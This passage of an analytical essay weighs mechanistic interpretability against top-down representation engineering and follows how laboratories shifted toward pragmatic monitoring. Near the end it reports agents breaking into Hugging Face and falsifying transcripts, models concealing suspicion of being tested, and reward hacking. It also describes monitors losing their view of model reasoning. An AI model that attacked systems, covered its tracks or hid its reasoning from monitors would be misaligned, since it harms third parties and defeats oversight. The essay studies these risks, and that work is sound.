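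Lee Sharkey, who works on a rival method, placed the setbacks in a longer history in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025). He used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that sciences do normal work, build up anomalies, enter a crisis and then adopt new foundations. In Sharkey's account, a first wave from about 2012 to 2021 studied single neurons and ran into polysemanticity. A second wave tried to address this with the idea of superposition and with sparse autoencoders, but by 2025 it was also in crisis. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and small dictionaries missed features while large ones split them. He thought DeepMind's negative results finally brought on the crisis.

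Sharkey hoped a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which his team was developing. This method splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that each do one job, so that only a few are needed for any given input. He admitted it did not yet work at scale.

His history fits the essay's cases, since feature visualisation and the BERT illusion belong to the first wave and sparse autoencoders to the second. If he is right, one method's failure is little evidence that the next will fail. But defenders of a field that never succeeded could give the same account indefinitely, so it is reassuring only if each wave leaves something that works better than what came before.

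### Goodfire's return to neurons

The strongest recent evidence for the field comes from renewed work on neurons, which the first wave of research had studied. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

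Those two figures do not show a fifty-fold improvement, because the models, the tools and the standard of judgement all changed. Cammarata says his number is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as "one thing". For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as natural growth from one idea to the next, but a stricter judge might say the neuron detects several things.

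Cammarata's argument about superposition may matter more. The original example was a car detector in Inception V1 that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata helped find that circuit, and he now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. He also retrained the network with modern changes to its design. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret.

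In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons sit in "expert" blocks, only some of which run for each word. When the Goodfire researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these blocks, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 2.9%. So most neurons hardly matter for any given word. A library of neuron descriptions can withstand the argument about compression only if this is true. But the neurons that matter change from word to word, and an average over ordinary text may hide large effects on rare cases.

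Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description as vague as "places in the United States" would do well, because random passages almost never mention the American West. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a much harder test.

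The figure would also mean less in practice than it seems to. If a neuron fired strongly in one passage in 1,000, a judge that missed 5% of those passages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly out of 100,000. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to simulate strong activations word by word. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

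On LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but pointed out that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, the same problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. These are good suggestions, because safety researchers mostly want explanations for unusual situations.

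Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe models are easy to interpret. This is a reason to want outside replication, which should be feasible because the Qwen models are open.

Even excellent descriptions of individual neurons would not explain a model's behaviour, which depends on how the neurons work together. Tigges and colleagues made a start by tracing which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output. To explain why a model refused a request or deceived a user, researchers would have to follow many such connections at once.

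### Interference between the parts

Networks send information between their parts through a shared channel with limited room, so some connections exist only as side effects of this limit, like the false readings when three features share two neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called these connections a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one prompt at a time. Anthropic had studied single prompts mainly to avoid them.

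Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) found such connections in a real but very small language model with one layer. The strongest direct connection from the word piece "IN" is to "utions". That ending never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the connection has makes the prediction worse. A researcher who read the weights literally would reach the absurd conclusion that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

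Turner and colleagues hoped to delete the interference and interpret what was left. They wrote out every connection between interpretable units, which expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the least effective 70% lowered the probability of the correct next token by only about 1% on average. But nearly half the connections in a random sample were helpful on average. Tens of millions would still have to be understood in a model with only one layer. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would leave fewer.

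Cammarata's claims and these results may both be true, since a network could have interpretable neurons but messy connections. Turner and colleagues point out that the interference appears even on the direct path from input words to output words, which has no neurons.

### Three senses of "scale"

Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern that mechanistic methods might not scale is mainly about larger models. In this sense, the methods have scaled fairly well. The tools for finding important components carried over to Chinchilla with little trouble, circuit tracing worked on a commercial model, and Cammarata reports results similar to his Qwen findings in models with up to trillions of parameters. The exception is reading a whole network from its weights. The best measurements of interference take a lot of computation even for the tiny model, and Turner and colleagues say that these measurements don't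 extend easily to frontier models.

Mechanistic methods have scaled much less well to longer behaviours. Lieberum and colleagues explained a single letter, and each of Anthropic's graphs explains a single output token, such as "Austin" or "rabbit". The couplet example covers slightly more, because a plan made at the line break shapes the words that follow. But a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs. If only a quarter of them gave satisfying insight, about 375 would not, and someone would still have to combine the other 125 into one account. AI agents now work for hours and produce far longer records. Barez and colleagues warn that larger models may reason in ways that researchers cannot yet trace.

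The amount of human labour required has changed the most since May 2025. The essay's complaint about months of work on Chinchilla was reasonable, and Lindsey and colleagues still grouped their features by hand. By late 2026, Goodfire's agents were writing the descriptions and running experiments to improve them. Researchers can therefore describe far more neurons than before, but they depend more on automatic tests to separate good descriptions from bad ones, and many poor descriptions will pass a test against random text.

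## The top-down alternative and the laboratories' change of priorities

Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative takes its name from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote. Other researchers had already probed and steered networks in similar ways. Zou and colleagues grouped these methods under one name, added some of their own, and argued that the field should study representations before neurons or circuits.

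### From contrasting prompts to a direction

The basic recipe has four steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For honesty, Zou and colleagues told the model to pretend to be an honest person making a statement, then a dishonest person making the same statement.
2. Run the prompts and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Find the direction *v* that separates the two groups. The simplest way is to subtract the average dishonest activation from the average honest one and scale the result to length 1. Zou and colleagues mostly used the first principal component. They took the difference within each pair, flipped the sign of every other difference, and found the line along which the results were most spread out.
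4. To read the concept in a new activation *h*, project it onto the direction by calculating *h* · *v*. To steer, replace *h* with *h′* = *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where α sets the strength.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The honest prompts give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and the dishonest ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

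The honest average has a reading of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the dishonest average has a reading of 2. A sensible cut-off is halfway between them, at 4.5. A new activation of (3, 2) has a reading of 3.4, which is on the dishonest side. Steering with α = 3 moves it to (4.8, 4.4), which has a reading of 6.4, on the honest side. In a real model the lists have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same, and the researcher doesn't need to know what any single neuron does.

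### Honesty and unlearning

Hendrycks and Hiscott claim that representation engineering can make models more honest, among other uses. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chose the true answer 36% of the time. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised this to 42%. Calculating a new difference between honest and dishonest prompts for each question raised it to 54%, but required extra runs of the model.

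These are real gains, but TruthfulQA is a poor measure of honesty, since a model that repeats a misconception may believe it. Hendrycks later co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which found that TruthfulQA scores largely track a model's general ability. He also co-wrote *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a better test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. A representation engineering method and simply telling models to be honest both made them more honest on that test, but neither made them reliably honest.

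The results for unlearning look more impressive. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while keeping them about the same on ordinary text. Its score on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58% to 57%. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested unlearning methods and found that most appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

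"The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" dismissed mechanistic findings because none had "stood the test of time", but this success has not done well by that standard either.

### Steering against a plain instruction

A user can get a model to talk about bridges by simply asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts. Christopher Potts, who defended interpretability against its sceptics, was one of the researchers. An AI judge gave each answer a single score from 0 to 2, based on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's request and read fluently.

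Prompting averaged about 0.89, steering with a difference of means 0.24, and steering with sparse autoencoder features 0.17. The principal-component method from the original representation engineering paper averaged 0.13, lower than the sparse autoencoders that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite as a failure.

Directions did much better at detecting whether a concept was present in a text. A difference of means scored 0.94, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while the sparse autoencoders scored 0.70. AxBench therefore supports the essay's preference for simple top-down methods for detecting concepts, but hardly for controlling a model's behavior.

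The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because most of the 500 concepts were topics or kinds of wording, which are easy to request in a prompt. Several of the same researchers soon developed a better way to train steering vectors, and they reported in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) that it narrowed the gap considerably. It also kept working when users tried to talk the model out of its instructions, whereas prompts often fail. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that steering with the vectors that individual neurons already write into the network worked about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

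### What happens when layers go missing

Hendrycks and Hiscott write in AI Frontiers that models largely keep their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and they call this a "strong argument" for the top-down approach. They do not name a study, but several support the observation.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of layers from open models and repaired the damage with a little retraining. The largest Llama 2 model could lose about half its layers before its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test collapsed. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without any retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next word. The damage was worst at the beginning and end of the network and mild in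 the middle.

The observation is broadly right, though the phrase "entire layers" obscures large differences between layers. Multiple-choice questions can also miss lost abilities, because a model can become much worse at writing or reasoning and still pick the right letter.

The inference from that evidence is weaker. Each layer in a modern language model adds its result to a running total that later layers also read, so deleting a layer removes one contribution but lets later layers read the others. Later parts may also make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. This compensation is a serious problem for circuit researchers, because switching off a part can make it look less important than it was. But it is also a mechanistic finding, and it explains the robustness better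 than "emergence" does.

Circuit researchers would agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that organisation matters more than any single component, because a circuit is a description of how components are organised. At most, the argument counts against labelling neurons one by one and stopping there. It gives no particular reason to think a single direction for honesty is the right description of that organisation.

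### Objections to directions, and the overlap between the camps

The most obvious limitation of representation engineering, which linear probes share, is that researchers have to name a concept before they can look for it, so they can't write contrasting prompts for a problem nobody has thought of.

A direction may also track something that merely accompanies the concept. If all the honest examples happened to be shorter, *v* would partly measure length. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true, and found that they often failed on sentences containing "not". Steering is a useful check because it shows whether a direction affects behaviour, but the direction may change tone or confidence along with honesty.

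Neither objection is fatal, because developers know many of the things they want to detect and can test a direction on unfamiliar examples. Mechanistic researchers also use top-down methods, which is a harder problem for the essay. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, used a difference of means to find that refusals in each of 13 open chat models depended on one direction. In September 2026 Goodfire, which also does mechanistic research, published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, about a clearly top-down probe for detecting agents that cheat on their tasks.

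The same people use both approaches, often in the same week, so it would be difficult to divide a budget between them. The more useful distinction is between trying to explain a whole model and trying to answer a particular question about it. The large laboratories have moved towards answering particular questions.

### DeepMind gives up on completeness

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers would choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, focus on those where they had an advantage over other safety researchers, and measure their progress by experiment. The team's earlier results with sparse autoencoders had shown why such measurement matters, since a method can seem insightful for years and then perform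 worse than a linear probe on a practical task.

If a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, the developer needs to know whether the model was sabotaging the code deliberately or was confused, since the two call for very different responses. The DeepMind team thinks interpretability can help settle a question like this, because answering it requires only enough evidence about one incident. Proving that a model will never sabotage anything would require a far more complete explanation, which the team does not expect to have. Nanda made much the same case for partial understanding earlier in 2025.

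According to a passage from the announcement quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. This supports the essay's advice not to make safety plans that depend on full reverse-engineering succeeding.

DeepMind did not replace circuits with representation engineering. The team's plans include probes and steering vectors, but also sparse autoencoders for suggesting hypotheses, experiments on written reasoning, and AI agents that investigate other models. Researchers are supposed to use whichever of these works.

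### Anthropic translates activations into English

Anthropic had been the firmest defender of the ambitious programme. In May 2026, its researchers introduced a tool that is hard to place on either side of the essay's division. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the original model and describes it in ordinary English. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this recovery more accurate.

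It is a sparse autoencoder that uses sentences instead of a dictionary of features. After initial training on summaries written by another Claude model, the two models could reconstruct 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

That objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could have developed a code that people can't read. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. A more serious problem is that the verbalizer produces false details. For example, it may describe a text as mentioning a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean historical records. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions for several words.

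Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the tool on an early version of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led them to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

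This case shows a clear advantage over representation engineering, because nobody would have thought to write contrasting prompts for "secretly Russian". It is also a counterexample to the claim of "roughly nonexistent" returns, but a modest one, because a careful search of the training data might have found the same examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions expressed such a suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. With so few sessions, the true rate for ordinary sessions could easily be 10%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence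 that Claude suspected a test.

Their better evidence came from an experiment with a steering vector, which they made by subtracting activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt that said the model was being tested. This is almost exactly the method of representation engineering. Steering towards "this is a test" made the descriptions mention testing more often, and steering away had the opposite effect. In another case, where Claude ignored a calculator's wrong answer, they checked the descriptions against an attribution graph, the circuit-tracing tool from the Dallas study. One audit therefore used top-down and bottom-up methods to check each other.

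### Anthropic's new horizon

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who had led the Dallas study, explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into components. The team now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, whereas translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

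Difficulty was only one reason for the laboratories' change of priorities. Developers have so far relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Lindsey worries that this written reasoning is becoming less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. The British government's AI Security Institute gave a similar warning a day earlier in its *Technical primer* (2026), saying that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

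The other main reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up what they had done. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to learn that from transcripts alone.

Hendrycks and Hiscott deserve some credit. Eighteen months after they called the complete, nuts-and-bolts ideal misguided, the laboratory most attached to that ideal gave it lower priority, and Lindsey describes new work on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which is close to what they recommended. But Lindsey bases his argument on a growing need for interpretability, so someone who accepted his reasons would want to change what the field does and would probably also want to increase its funding.

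### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered DeepMind's announcement within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Gao argued that the field should still try to understand networks fully, for two reasons. First, some questions, such as whether a model is scheming, are very hard to settle from the outside. Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Second, future AI may be built quite differently, which could make a safety method stop working without warning. Researchers are more likely to foresee such a failure if they understand why the method works.

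Gao had some supporting results. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. But such models are far more expensive to train and run, and the team had not made the method work at large scale.

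The second reason seems stronger to me, or would if the timescale were longer. Understanding that comes after the systems it was meant for is not much use, so Anthropic's 6-to-18-month horizon is hard to argue with.

OpenAI's leaders nevertheless became more interested in mechanistic interpretability during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and the evaluation group METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither.

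OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire as staff tried to understand the summer's breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that he was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the four outside groups that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Goodfire is an odd choice of independent assessor if OpenAI was recently considering buying it.

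These talks, at a price of more than $5 billion, count against the essay's forecast of where sensible money would go, as does Anthropic's case for more internal monitoring. The price is evidence of demand, though people have paid a great deal for research that came to nothing. The decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic support the essay's advice to plan without a complete explanation of the model. They don't support shrinking the field or replacing it with representation engineering, because both teams kept the top-down tools they already used and continued to use bottom-up ones where those helped.
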